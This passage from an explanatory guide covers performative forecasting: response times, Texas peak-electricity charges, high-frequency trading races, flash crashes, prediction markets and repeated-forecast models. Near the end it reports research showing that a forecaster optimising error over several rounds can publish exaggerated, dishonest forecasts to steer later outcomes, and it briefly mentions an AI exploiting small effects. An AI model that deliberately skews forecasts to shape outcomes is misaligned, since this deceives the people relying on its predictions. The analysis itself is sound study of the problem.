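The sum runs over groups of responders, such as drivers, factories or traders. For group i, Tᵢ is the response time and Dᵢ is the effect delay. The probability P is the share of the group's response that affects the target within the lead time. The number kᵢ is how far the group would move the expected outcome per unit change in the forecast if everyone in the group had enough time. It is positive if the group pushes the outcome towards the forecast and negative if the group pushes it away.

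Influence usually grows gradually with lead time. Each P can rise but not fall as L increases, because anyone who can respond within an hour can also respond within a day. P rises in steps if people act at set times, such as when a factory changes shifts, and smoothly if their response times are spread out, as in the evacuation example. It stops rising once everyone has had time to respond.

The total can still fall if different groups' responses have opposite effects. If a petrol shortage is forecast, drivers fill their tanks the same day, which makes the shortage worse (k = 0.3), while suppliers need two days to deliver extra fuel (k = −0.3). The forecast's influence is 0.3 after one day and zero after three. But the target isn't isolated on the third day, because both responses are large and may not cancel every time.

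If every k is zero, as for an eclipse, influence is zero at every lead time. This makes k worth checking first, because there is no need to estimate response times if nobody can affect the target.

The shortest lead time at which a forecast can change the outcome is the response time of the fastest group with a nonzero k, so using the average response time can be misleading. Suppose 99 savers each need ten hours to act on a forecast of a share price, and one investment fund needs a minute. If the forecast is released one hour ahead, the fund can act 59 minutes before the price is fixed, and it may be the only one of the hundred large enough to move the price. The average response time is about 9.9 hours, so someone relying on it would miss this risk. Step three covers trading software, which can act even faster.

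The model treats groups as independent, but in a bank run the slower depositors respond to the withdrawals of the faster ones. It also assumes that more time lets more people take the same action. If some people shelter from a tornado when they have five minutes but drive off when they have thirty, the effect of their response depends on the lead time, so k would have to vary with L. The model also assumes that doubling a change in the forecast doubles the response, but many people do nothing until a forecast crosses some level and then respond fully.

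### Forecasts of peak electricity demand

A forecast of peak electricity demand can defeat itself, because large users can save money by cutting their consumption when they expect a peak. In Texas, large users pay for the transmission network according to how much power they draw during the *four coincident peaks* (4CP), which are the busiest 15-minute intervals in each month from June to September. Nobody knows for certain which interval was the busiest until the month is over, so users rely on forecasts.

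The consultancy Charles River Associates gives the 2025 charge as $68.55 per kilowatt per year in a report published with Collins's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026). At that rate, a factory that draws one megawatt less in all four intervals would save about $68,550. The electricity supplier Vistra emails customers the day before a forecast peak and again on the day (*Using Less to Save More With 4 Coincident Peak*).

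The cuts are large enough to alter the peak. On 18 August 2025, demand on the grid run by ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas, reached 83,878 megawatts. *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review* (Woodfin and Collins, 2025) estimates that demand would have reached 88,530 megawatts if nobody had cut back. It attributes 1,501 megawatts of the difference to users avoiding the 4CP charges and 3,151 megawatts to cryptocurrency miners. Not all of the reduction was a response to forecasts of the peak, since miners also switch off when the current price of electricity is high.

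The timing of the cuts is better evidence that people are responding to an expected peak. Charles River Associates examined 24 days in the summer of 2024 and found that users cut an average of 3,509 megawatts in the hour before 5 p.m., when a charging peak was likely. They cut only 1,331 megawatts later on the same days, when demand minus wind and solar output was highest and cuts were often more useful to the grid. The sample includes only days with cuts of at least 2,500 megawatts in the earlier hour, so it exaggerates the difference on a typical day.

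Users also respond to a pattern they already know. Vistra reports that 95% of the charging intervals since 2012 fell between 4 and 5 p.m. on a weekday. A factory that shuts down at that time every hot weekday would make the same cuts whatever the daily forecast was. S(L) should include only the part of the response that changes with the forecast.

Zarnikau and Thal (2013), in *The response of large industrial energy consumers to four coincident peak (4CP)*, found that the largest industrial users in Texas reduced consumption by up to 4%. The cuts usually lasted two to three hours because the users didn't know which 15 minutes would count.

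Ontario charges large electricity users according to their demand in the five busiest hours of the year. These users act on a forecast published by the grid operator, IESO, which covers demand for the next 24 hours and shows whether it could be one of the ten highest peaks. According to IESO's *Increasing consumer participation helping meet peak demand* (2017), users in the scheme cut more than 1,500 megawatts in a September week when demand peaked at 21,786 megawatts. IESO's *Industrial Conservation Initiative Update* (2022) gives a figure of 1,200 megawatts for 2021. Users can respond with anything from a small reduction to a full shutdown (Hydro One, 2026).

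### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. Let f be the forecast of tomorrow's peak and y the actual peak, in units chosen so that demand would reach 100 if nobody cut back. Users ignore any forecast of 80 or less. Above that, they cut more as the forecast rises:

y = 100 + S × (f − 80), for f of at least 80.

Suppose there is one group of users, with k = −0.5 and an effect delay of zero. If all of them have time to respond, each extra unit in the forecast reduces the peak by half a unit. Suppose also that none can respond within 10 minutes, 40% can within 2 hours and 90% can within 24 hours. S is then −0.5 multiplied by the share who have time to respond.

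Setting y = f gives the self-consistent forecast:

f = (100 − 80S) / (1 − S).

| Lead time | Users who can respond | S | Peak after a forecast of 100 | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 hours | 40% | −0.2 | 96 | 96.7 |
| 24 hours | 90% | −0.45 | 91 | 93.8 |

With a lead time of 10 minutes, the target is isolated, and the forecaster can publish the best estimate of demand. A day ahead, the same forecast of 100 is 9 units too high. This error comes entirely from the response to the forecast, so it would occur even if the forecaster had predicted the weather and the behaviour of every air conditioner perfectly.

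Publishing 93.8 would remove the error but lead to a higher peak, because users who read 93.8 cut about 6 units, whereas users who read 100 cut 9. A grid operator short of power may therefore prefer to publish 100, even though it is inaccurate. It can also publish a conditional forecast of 100 without cuts and 91 with the cuts users normally make when they read 100. ERCOT's planners do something similar in forecasting the summer peak. *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook* (Woodfin, 2026) describes adding about 4,300 megawatts to the base forecast to undo the 4CP response seen in 2025.

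The invented response to a day-ahead forecast is stronger than the real one. A forecast of 100 made a day ahead reduces the peak by 9%, while all the cuts on 18 August 2025 came to about 5% of what ERCOT estimated demand would have been without them. But the invented figure of 0% at 10 minutes is too low for Texas, where some cryptocurrency miners switch off almost as soon as prices jump.

### When response times are poorly known

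For most targets, nobody has measured the response time. Minson and colleagues had a similar difficulty because earthquakes grow at different speeds. They assumed the fastest physically plausible growth, so their warning times are upper limits that real systems can approach but not reach.

The same method works for response times, but whether to assume short or long ones depends on the purpose. A forecaster who wants to show that a target is isolated should assume the shortest response time and effect delay that any responder could plausibly achieve. An emergency planner who wants to know whether a town can evacuate should assume long ones. Using the planner's estimate to show isolation would be a serious mistake, because it leaves out the people who might respond in time.

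A forecaster can then calculate the largest influence the forecast could have. If pᵢ is the highest plausible share of group i's response that could take effect in time, then in the model

|S(L)| ≤ Σ |kᵢ| × pᵢ.

In the electricity example, suppose at most 5% of users can respond within 10 minutes. The size of the influence is then at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and a forecast of 100 lowers the peak by at most 0.5. If the forecast is usually off by 2 units for other reasons, this effect hardly matters for accuracy. It might still matter to someone with a large bet on whether demand will exceed 99.8, or to an AI system that can gain by repeatedly exploiting small effects.

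Contracts and regulations provide a first estimate of response times. ERCOT pays some users to cut demand in an emergency, and *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) lists two classes, one that must respond within 10 minutes and one within 30. These are deadlines, so users may respond sooner, and a forecaster who treated 10 minutes as the minimum would miss the miners who respond within seconds.

It's also easy to start measuring the response time too late. When ERCOT last called on these emergency users, on 6 September 2023, 60% of them had already cut their demand before the instruction arrived, according to the consultants' report in Collins. Measured from the instruction, their response time was negative. High prices had given them an earlier signal. ERCOT (2025) notes that more large users now act before it calls on them. A forecaster judging a particular forecast therefore has to check what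 responders already knew, because acting on an earlier signal doesn't show that they can respond quickly to the new one.

Estimates also go out of date. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Texas approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. ERCOT has also been developing software that warns its operators of forecast shortages so that they can order large users to cut back beforehand. Such changes shorten response times. A change in the charges could alter k. According to Mondaq's *Request For Comments On Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*, a draft report by the state's regulator recommends using more than four peaks and measuring each over a longer interval. State law requires the regulator to amend its rules by 31 December 2026. Influence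 estimated from the summer of 2025 may therefore be wrong for the summer of 2027, even if every factory can shut down as quickly as before.

If a forecaster can't find a credible lower limit on the response time, it is safer to treat the target as reflexive and publish a conditional forecast. Experiments can later replace the guesses with a measured S(L).

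## Step three: look for machines that respond faster than people

A forecast released a hundredth of a second before its target becomes final should be safe from human reactions, because nobody could read it in time. People need a few seconds to act even on an earthquake alert. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) puts the human limit at about one second to notice something and react. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in checkmate.

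Share prices are a hard test of that reasoning because programs do most of the trading and can act without a person reading anything. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, cite an estimate that algorithms accounted for 92% of trading volume on American stock markets in 2019. The fastest programs belong to high-frequency trading firms, which compete to act on new information first.

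### From a price forecast to a price change

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which traders have offered to buy or sell a share. In this invented example, the highest offer to buy is $99.99, and these shares are for sale:

| Price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|
| $100.00 | 200 |
| $100.01 | 300 |
| $100.03 | 500 |

The mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, is $99.995. Suppose a program forecasts that the mid-price will be $100.02 in five milliseconds. The program sends an order to buy 600 shares, which takes all those offered at $100.00 and $100.01 and another 100 at $100.03. The cheapest share still for sale now costs $100.03, so the mid-price is $100.01. The order has already produced 1.5 cents of the 2.5-cent rise that the program forecast.

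*Price impact* is the difference between the price after an order and what the price would have been at the same moment without it. Economists often summarise it with a coefficient called Kyle's lambda (λ), so that an order for Q shares moves the price by λ × Q. In practice, the impact of large orders grows more slowly than their size. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) describes a square-root law as a robust regularity, with an order four times as large moving the price about twice as far.

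A forecast can also move the price without a trade. If the trader offering 200 shares at $100.00 has a program that makes the same forecast, the program will cancel the offer, and the best price for buyers will rise to $100.01.

Keeping the forecast secret doesn't prevent any of this, because the forecaster can respond to it too. When one program both forecasts and trades, it doesn't have to tell or convince anyone, so the slowest stages of a human response disappear. If the program's goal is profit, its own impact on the price is a cost. It paid an average of $100.01 a share, although the first 200 shares cost only $100.00 each. If the goal is instead to forecast the mid-price accurately, the impact helps, and the program would do better still by buying more shares than it could profitably trade.

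### Races measured in microseconds

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) examines how fast trading firms respond. It uses all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange about FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages include failed attempts to trade, such as an order for shares that someone else has just bought, so they identify the losers of a race as well as the winners.

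A typical race begins with a public signal. If futures on American shares rise in Chicago, related assets elsewhere are briefly too cheap. Every firm watching Chicago can forecast that those assets' prices are about to rise. Some firms try to buy at the old prices while the firms that posted those prices try to cancel their offers. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

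The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day per share but accounted for 22% of the value traded. The gap between the first success and the first failure was most often 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), with a median of 46 and a mean of 79. In about 4% of races, the first message to arrive lost because of small random delays inside the exchange.

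Those gaps are the margins by which firms won, not the time they took to respond. Aquilina and colleagues found that the fastest firms could react to an update from the exchange and get a reply back to it in 29 microseconds. The exchange then typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result. The total is less than a fifth of a millisecond, so in 2015 a lead time of one millisecond was already long enough for a machine to change a London share price.

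That figure applies to a program running close to the exchange and reacting to a simple signal. The response takes longer if the forecast needs more computing or comes from far away. Chicago is about 6,350 kilometres from London, and light takes about 21 milliseconds to cover that distance. A forecast first released in Chicago therefore can't affect a London price any sooner than that, and this is one of the few lower limits on response time that technology won't reduce.

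The races may also affect the timing of a price move more than the price it finally reaches. If the fast firms had ignored the signal from Chicago, slower traders would probably have corrected the London price soon afterwards. The firms' response could therefore have a large effect on the price one millisecond later but very little effect on the price a minute later.

An exchange could deliberately lengthen the delay. Aquilina and colleagues discuss *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and executes them together instead of one at a time. A forecast released just after one auction's deadline could not affect that auction's price, however fast the machines were. They estimate that ending the races with market designs of this kind would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

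### Price jumps too fast for people

The average race is worth only about half the smallest amount a price can move. Johnson and colleagues looked for much larger movements in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. They counted an event when a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or more than ten per trading day across the market. Two of their examples, a crash and a spike, each lasted 25 milliseconds.

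They argue from the distribution of the events' sizes that below about one second the market enters an "all-machine phase". The sizes of events longer than a second follow a power law, meaning that larger events become rarer at a steady proportional rate. Price movements over longer periods show the same pattern. When they include shorter events, the sizes stop following a power law, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes.

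Their explanation is crowding. Very fast programs have to be simple, which leaves few strategies to choose from, so many programs use the same one. If 100 traders act independently, their buying and selling mostly cancels out, and the typical imbalance is about 10 orders (the square root of 100), but it can reach 100 if they all follow the same rule. The journal version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), also describes an abrupt change to an all-machine phase.

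Other researchers dispute the cause. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 such events in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the best price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, one order alone met the 0.8% threshold. A person could have sent that order, so the jump can be explained without machines reacting to one another. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, which is a weakness for events that last milliseconds, although the sequence of trades within each second was known.

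Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame the market's rules and its division among many exchanges. They point especially to intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange executes immediately without checking whether another exchange has a better price. Braun and colleagues report that Golub, Keane and Poon traced about 68% of the events to such orders.

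Henrichs and colleagues repeated the analysis with much finer timestamps for 100 heavily traded shares. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on one day in January. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened before the jumps, and the largest jumps followed relatively little trading. Most events happened soon after the market opened or after it closed, when order books are thin. They conclude that a shortage of orders is the main cause and that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine then sends the order that moves the price.

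This weakens the case for an all-machine phase, and it means that the number of jumps can't be used to count machine responses. It does much less to show that a very short forecast can't change what it forecasts. A person who sent the order behind a 25-millisecond crash must have decided to send it before the crash began, so they could not have been responding to a forecast released at that moment, but a program could have been. If the order book is thin, even a modest order from that program can move the price a long way.

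### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, people and machines together produced a crash across the whole American stock market in five minutes, according to Johnson and colleagues. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day. Braun and colleagues report that some shares lost nearly all their value while others rose more than a thousandfold. The fall ended after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major share-index future for five seconds, and prices then recovered quickly.

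In five minutes, a trader could see prices falling and sell, or switch off a program that would otherwise have kept buying, but nobody had time to investigate the cause and intervene. The exchanges cancelled some of the trades later that day, and regulators afterwards limited how far prices could move in a short period.

Nobody can neatly separate the human responses in the crash from the machine responses. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* summarises official reports and academic studies of the crash and of a similar event in the US government bond market in October 2014. Investigators struggled to isolate any one firm's part because interactions among algorithms had made the markets so complex and opaque. So a forecaster may not be able to tell from the record which responders started a movement and which only continued it.

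### Why old prices can't reveal a forecast's influence

A trading firm normally tests a forecasting program on historical prices. Schmitt proves that such a test can't generally measure how much the program will change prices once it starts trading. In the simplest version of the model, a program reads the market's history H, makes a forecast and trades an amount A because of it. The next outcome is

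Y = μ(H) + βA + ε,

where μ(H) is what would be expected without the trade, β is the effect of each unit traded and ε is random noise. In the historical data the program was not trading, so A is zero and β disappears from the equation. The same data fit every value of β equally well.

Suppose the program's forecast is exactly μ(H), and the noise has variance σ². The forecast's average squared error on historical data is σ², the lowest possible. When the program trades on the forecast, the average squared error is σ² + β² × E[A²], where E[A²] is the average squared size of its trades. More historical data would not reduce this error, because none of it contains the program's trades.

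Schmitt also shows that the program with the better historical record can become the less accurate one when many traders adopt it. Let H now be a signal that predicts a share's return. If many funds buy on the same signal, they push up the price before most of them have finished buying, and less of the return remains. One program forecasts the full return, H, and a more cautious one forecasts a quarter of it. The table gives their average squared errors for the values in Schmitt's example, where α measures how heavily traders act on a program's forecasts.

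| Adoption (α) | Error of the full forecast | Error of the cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (historical data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.444 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The cautious forecast was too low on historical data, but it becomes more accurate as trading reduces the return. Each error comes from a market where traders use that program, so the two columns describe different markets.

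The third, more encouraging result is that a firm can estimate β by varying its trades at random, and the uncertainty in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of trades. Schmitt also shows that a historical test is reasonable when the program's trades are small or the price hardly reacts to them. The program's sophistication doesn't matter here, since a crude rule that controls billions of dollars can distort prices more than a large neural network that trades ten shares.

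All of this is theoretical. The equations cover one step ahead and treat price impact as proportional to trade size, which contradicts the square-root law. Schmitt presents the numerical example as an illustration, not as evidence about any real market. But the first result doesn't depend on a realistic market, because it shows that the historical test fails even in a very simple one.

### A model of prices that follow forecasts

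Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, model the feedback over continuous time. They study market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the difference. Each firm centres its two offers on a *reservation price*, r, which is what it thinks the share is worth to it. For a firm that doesn't mind risk, r is simply its forecast of the price at the end of the trading period. The market price s then follows

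ds = ε(r − s)dt + σdW.

The first term pulls the price towards r, and ε is now the strength of that pull. The second term adds random movement. If r stays constant, the equation implies that setting it $1 higher raises the expected price after a time L by 1 − e^(−εL) dollars. With an invented ε of 0.7 per second, that is 97 cents after five seconds, 50 cents after one second and 0.07 cents after a millisecond.

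In this model the influence is tiny at very short lead times but never zero, because the equation has no minimum response time and the price starts to move towards r immediately. Since that is an assumption, the model can't show that a millisecond forecast affects a real price. The London data are much better evidence of whether it does.

The main result is that if market makers don't mind risk, the only self-consistent forecast is that the price will stay where it is. If most of them expect the price to rise and set their offers accordingly, they push the price up themselves, and a firm that understands this can profit by trading against them.

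The answer changes when firms want to avoid holding too many shares. In Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov's standard 2008 model, a firm with too many shares lowers its offers to attract buyers. If most firms do this at once, they drive the price down. Kleitsikas and colleagues find that a self-consistent firm has to lower its reservation price by (e^(ετ) − 1)/(ετ) times the usual amount, where τ is the time left in the trading period. If ετ is 1, the adjustment is 1.72 times as large.

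Across 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, a strategy that allowed for the feedback earned more than the standard one once ε exceeded about 4 in the model's units. The paper does not test this on market data, so the size of ε in a real market remains unknown.

### Fast responses in prediction markets

A responder who controls the target directly can act quickly without a machine. According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of Kalshi and Polymarket bet about $84,000 on which words people would say during the quarterly results call of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 30 October 2025. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, ended the call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

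A speaker can choose a word and say it within a few seconds, and it counts immediately. Any forecast of these bets released more than a few seconds before the call ended could have affected their outcome. Armstrong didn't need to interfere with a measurement, as someone may have done with the weather sensor in Paris. It's less clear that the odds did affect the outcome. Armstrong might have read the same list whatever probability the market gave each word. If so, the existence of the bets changed the outcome, but the forecast did not. If he chose words because the odds suggested they would go unsaid, the odds were self-defeating.

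Software could shorten response times for many other targets. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that AI systems can speed up the loop in which people see a market's odds, act on them and change the outcome. AI tools summarise the odds for analysts, and trading programs read them directly. If many systems read the same number, they may also respond in the same way at nearly the same time, without agreeing to do so. People would then have less time to correct a misleading price before others act on it.

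Nechepurenko calls the discussion of AI forward-looking and its strongest claims speculative, because there is little research on the subject. Nechepurenko presents a narrower claim as well grounded, which is that AI systems can make responses to market odds faster, more widespread and more alike. The paper includes no measurements of how much faster, and Nechepurenko acknowledges that nobody can observe what donors, journalists or officials would have done without the odds.

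Its data on the 2024 American presidential election do suggest why speed could matter. After the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in June, the price of a Polymarket contract on a Trump victory jumped by about 11 cents on the dollar, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it had started. A program that responded within seconds would have acted on the full jump, while someone who checked the next morning would have seen a small change. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by a similar amount but stayed there, so fast and slow readers would have acted on much the same price.

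Faster reading shortens some responses more than others. In April 2024, after a report of high inflation, the market-implied probability of a cut in American interest rates that June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Programs can trade bonds on such a number immediately, but the Federal Reserve's committee still has to meet and vote. Automation can therefore shorten the response time for bond prices to milliseconds, but it hardly changes the response time for the decision on interest rates.

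### The fastest connected responder

As in step two, the fastest responder sets the limit on a safe lead time, but only connected responders count. A responder is connected if it receives the forecast, or something that reveals it (such as the forecaster's own order), and can affect the target without waiting for anyone slower. A fast program that only displays a forecast on a manager's screen is not connected, because the manager still has to act. If the company lets the program place orders itself, the response time can fall from minutes to microseconds.

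In the invented electricity example from step two, a forecast of 100 released ten minutes ahead had no effect. Suppose 40% of users install controllers that read the forecast and cut consumption within a minute. The same forecast now reduces the peak from 100 to 96, although the weather, the factories and the lead time have not changed.

The forecaster could not detect the effect from records made before the controllers were installed because, as Schmitt notes, such records contain no automated responses from which to estimate it. A forecaster who claims that a target is isolated should therefore date the claim, list the automated systems that can act on the forecast, and recheck the list whenever someone connects a new system.

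## Step four: check whether earlier forecasts shape later outcomes

When forecasts come out every day or every week, a response that is too slow to change one forecast's target can still change a later one. Steps two and three left out these slow responses because they compared one forecast with one target. For example, a factory that needs three days to react to Monday's forecast of Tuesday's electricity demand will miss Tuesday but can still change demand on Thursday.

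### A late estimate in a weekly series

In this invented example, a tourist office estimates how many people visited a town each week. It publishes the estimate on Sunday night, after the week's visitors have gone home. Coach companies read it and decide how many trips to run the following week. Let x(t) be the number of visitors in week t and f(t) the office's estimate of it:

x(t+1) = a + 0.6x(t) + 0.3f(t).

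The 0.6 reflects the effect of visitors recommending the town to friends, regardless of what the office publishes. The 0.3 is the coach companies' response to the estimate. If a is 10 and the estimates are accurate, the town settles at 100 visitors a week, because 10 + 60 + 30 = 100.

Suppose the office publishes 110 in a week when 100 people came. The table shows how many extra visitors come in later weeks, depending on what the office publishes next.

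| Weeks after the first error | Accurate estimates from then on | Estimates of 100 from then on | Estimates 10 too high every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 1.08 | 8.13 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 19.5 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 30 |

A forecast that comes too late to affect its own target can still affect later outcomes in the same series. For example, a GDP nowcast for a finished quarter can't change that quarter's GDP, but it can influence GDP in later quarters.

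Accurate estimates prolong the effect of the error. After the error, 103 people come, the office correctly reports 103, and the coach companies respond to that number too. In total, the error leads to 30 extra visits, compared with 7.5 if the office went back to publishing 100.

The office's accuracy record would show very little of this. If the estimates are always 10 too high, the town gets 130 visitors a week and the estimates are 140. An auditor would find the error of 10 but not the 30 extra visitors. If the office made only a single error, the auditor would find no further errors, although the extra visitors would keep coming.

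The effect fades because 0.6 + 0.3 is less than 1. If the coach companies responded more strongly, with 0.5 in place of 0.3, each extra visitor would lead to 1.1 extra visitors the next week. A single error would then grow by 10% a week, even if every later estimate were accurate.

### Groups that respond at different speeds

The basic model of performative prediction has no memory, because the data depend only on the predictive model now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace its distribution map with a *transition map*:

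d′ = Tr(d; θ).

The new distribution of data, d′, depends on the previous distribution, d, as well as on the model θ.

In one of their examples, several groups of people learn about new models at different speeds. Suppose a bank releases a new lending model every month. Well-informed applicants adapt to it at once, others a month late, and the slowest two months late. The model from two months ago can affect this month's data on the slowest applicants, but this month's model can't. Even if the bank stops changing its model, the data will keep shifting for another two months.

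Brown and colleagues prove conditions under which a bank that retrains on the latest data every round will eventually settle on one model. Let ε measure how strongly the new data respond to a change in the old data or in the model. The result also depends on the loss, through its curvature (at least γ) and how quickly its slope can change (at most β). Without memory, retraining settles if

εβ/γ < 1.

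With memory, the condition is stricter:

ε + εβ/γ < 1.

In the squared-error example, β equals γ, so the limit on ε falls from 1 to 1/2. Each outcome is 1 + ε × (the last outcome) + ε × (the forecast), and retraining sets the next forecast equal to the latest outcome. If ε is 0.7, each change in the forecast is 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts never settle. Without the last outcome in the formula, each change would be only 0.7 times as large as the one before, and the forecasts would settle.

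Brown and colleagues show that when people differ only in how late they respond, the weaker condition is enough for retraining to settle, though the delay makes it take longer.

The bank could also wait until every group has caught up before retraining. Brown and colleagues simulated this using credit records of 18,357 people, copied into three groups. Waiting took fewer rounds of retraining when responses were weak or moderate, but more time overall. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. They had expected waiting to be fairer to slow groups but found no clear advantage.

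They acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check that people respond according to a fixed transition map, let alone to measure ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying a series of models and recording how people responded to each. The theorems therefore show what would follow from a given response, but provide little evidence about how people respond.

### Steering over several rounds

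Carry-over also means that a forecaster scored over many rounds can publish a worse forecast now to make later outcomes easier to predict. The argument that a forecaster can't improve its score by steering an isolated target therefore holds only for a single forecast.

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for yes-or-no outcomes, using a linear rule like the one for the town. It distinguishes two cases. In *slow deployment*, people adapt to a forecast before it is tested, as when a company can update its estimate of a drug's effectiveness only after a long trial. In *rapid deployment*, the forecaster updates so often that people adapt only after the test, so a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it is tested against. This may happen with forecasts of road congestion.

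The best forecast is the true probability when there is only one round of rapid deployment, but usually not when there are two. As an invented example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening this round, and its chance next round will be 35% plus half of whatever the forecaster publishes now. An honest forecast of 70% leaves the chance at 70%. If the forecaster wants the lowest total squared error, with the second round counting 0.8 times as much as the first, Tsoy and colleagues' formula gives 80% as the best first forecast.

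| First forecast | Chance next round | Expected error, round one | Expected error, round two | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.378 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.22 | 0.1875 | 0.370 |

The exaggerated forecast makes the first score slightly worse. It improves the second score by more, because an event with a 75% chance is easier to predict than one with a 70% chance. The second forecast is honest because there is no later round to influence.

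If the rounds continued indefinitely, the forecaster could score even better by publishing 100% every time. The chance of the event would rise to 85%, so every later forecast would overstate it by 15 percentage points. Even so, the expected squared error would fall to 0.15 a round, compared with 0.21 for honest forecasts.

The steering comes from minimising total error over many rounds, not from updating often. In the same model, a forecaster who repeats the last observed probability has no long-run bias. This is one reason it matters how developers train an AI system to predict, and whether its training excludes feedback from its own earlier forecasts.

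When people react strongly to a forecast by doing the opposite of what it suggests, minimising the total error can also make outcomes unstable. Tsoy and colleagues give an example with two roads, where the forecasts swing between extremes and the traffic swings from one road to the other.

This assumes that the forecaster knows how people respond, but in a simulation of slow deployment, a forecaster without that knowledge learned it by publishing extreme forecasts at random for four rounds. The analysis covers only a linear response, which may be a reasonable approximation when the forecast's influence is weak but is less reliable when that influence is strong.

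### Who adapts to whom

People can also respond to a forecaster's habits before any particular forecast appears. Ride-hailing drivers have sometimes logged off together to create an apparent shortage, so that the company's pricing algorithm would raise fares, and logged back on once it had. They could act before seeing a new fare because they already knew how the algorithm would react.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses spam filtering to argue that relative speed determines who adapts to whom. If a company keeps the same filter for months, spammers can study it and write emails that get past it, so the company leads and the spammers follow. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, an email that beats today's filter will soon stop working. Spammers then do better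 to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted, which makes them the leaders and the company the follower.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. One side must adapt much faster than the other, and people must learn well enough that in the long run they do about as well as the best fixed choice would have done. The company must also be able to tell how fast people adapt.

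Both sides can benefit when the company follows. In one of the paper's examples, people can raise their predicted scores by shifting their features by up to a fixed amount, but this doesn't change the real outcome. Suppose the most they can shift is 2 units, the outcome has no random noise, and the true effect of the features has size 1.

| | Company leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| How far people shift their features | 2 units | 1 unit |
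| Average gain in predicted score | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Company's loss | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When people lead, they inflate their features less because they know that the retrained model would give less weight to inflated features. Other games can favour leading, so this result isn't general.

Faster updating therefore doesn't isolate a forecaster from the people whose behavior it forecasts. An experiment that changed one day's forecast could also miss the effect entirely, because drivers who log off to trigger a price rise would do so whatever the last forecast was. They would have no reason to do this if the company set fares another way.

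### Standing responses

People who receive forecasts regularly can decide in advance what to do at each forecast level. For example, a hospital could tell its nurses to give fluids whenever a model puts a patient's risk of dangerously low blood pressure above 20%. This *standing response* is much faster than a new decision because the doctors have already judged the model credible and chosen the treatment. When a new forecast arrives, the nurses only have to see it and act. A response that once took an hour might now take five minutes, and software could make it even faster.

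Many institutions tie actions to predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes how public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, and students below it are more likely to graduate. An average value of S(L) would hide a jump like this.

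Earlier forecasts help determine whether people set up standing responses. A hospital is more likely to automate its response to a model that has been right for years, so a good record can shorten the response time for the next forecast. A bad record can weaken the response. As step two described, tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more past false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* also estimates that a fall in the national share of false alarms reduced deaths by 4–11% and injuries by 4–13%. This is unusually direct evidence that earlier warnings affect how many people a later tornado kills. Other research on how people respond after false alarms has found mixed results.

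### Estimating the delay from data

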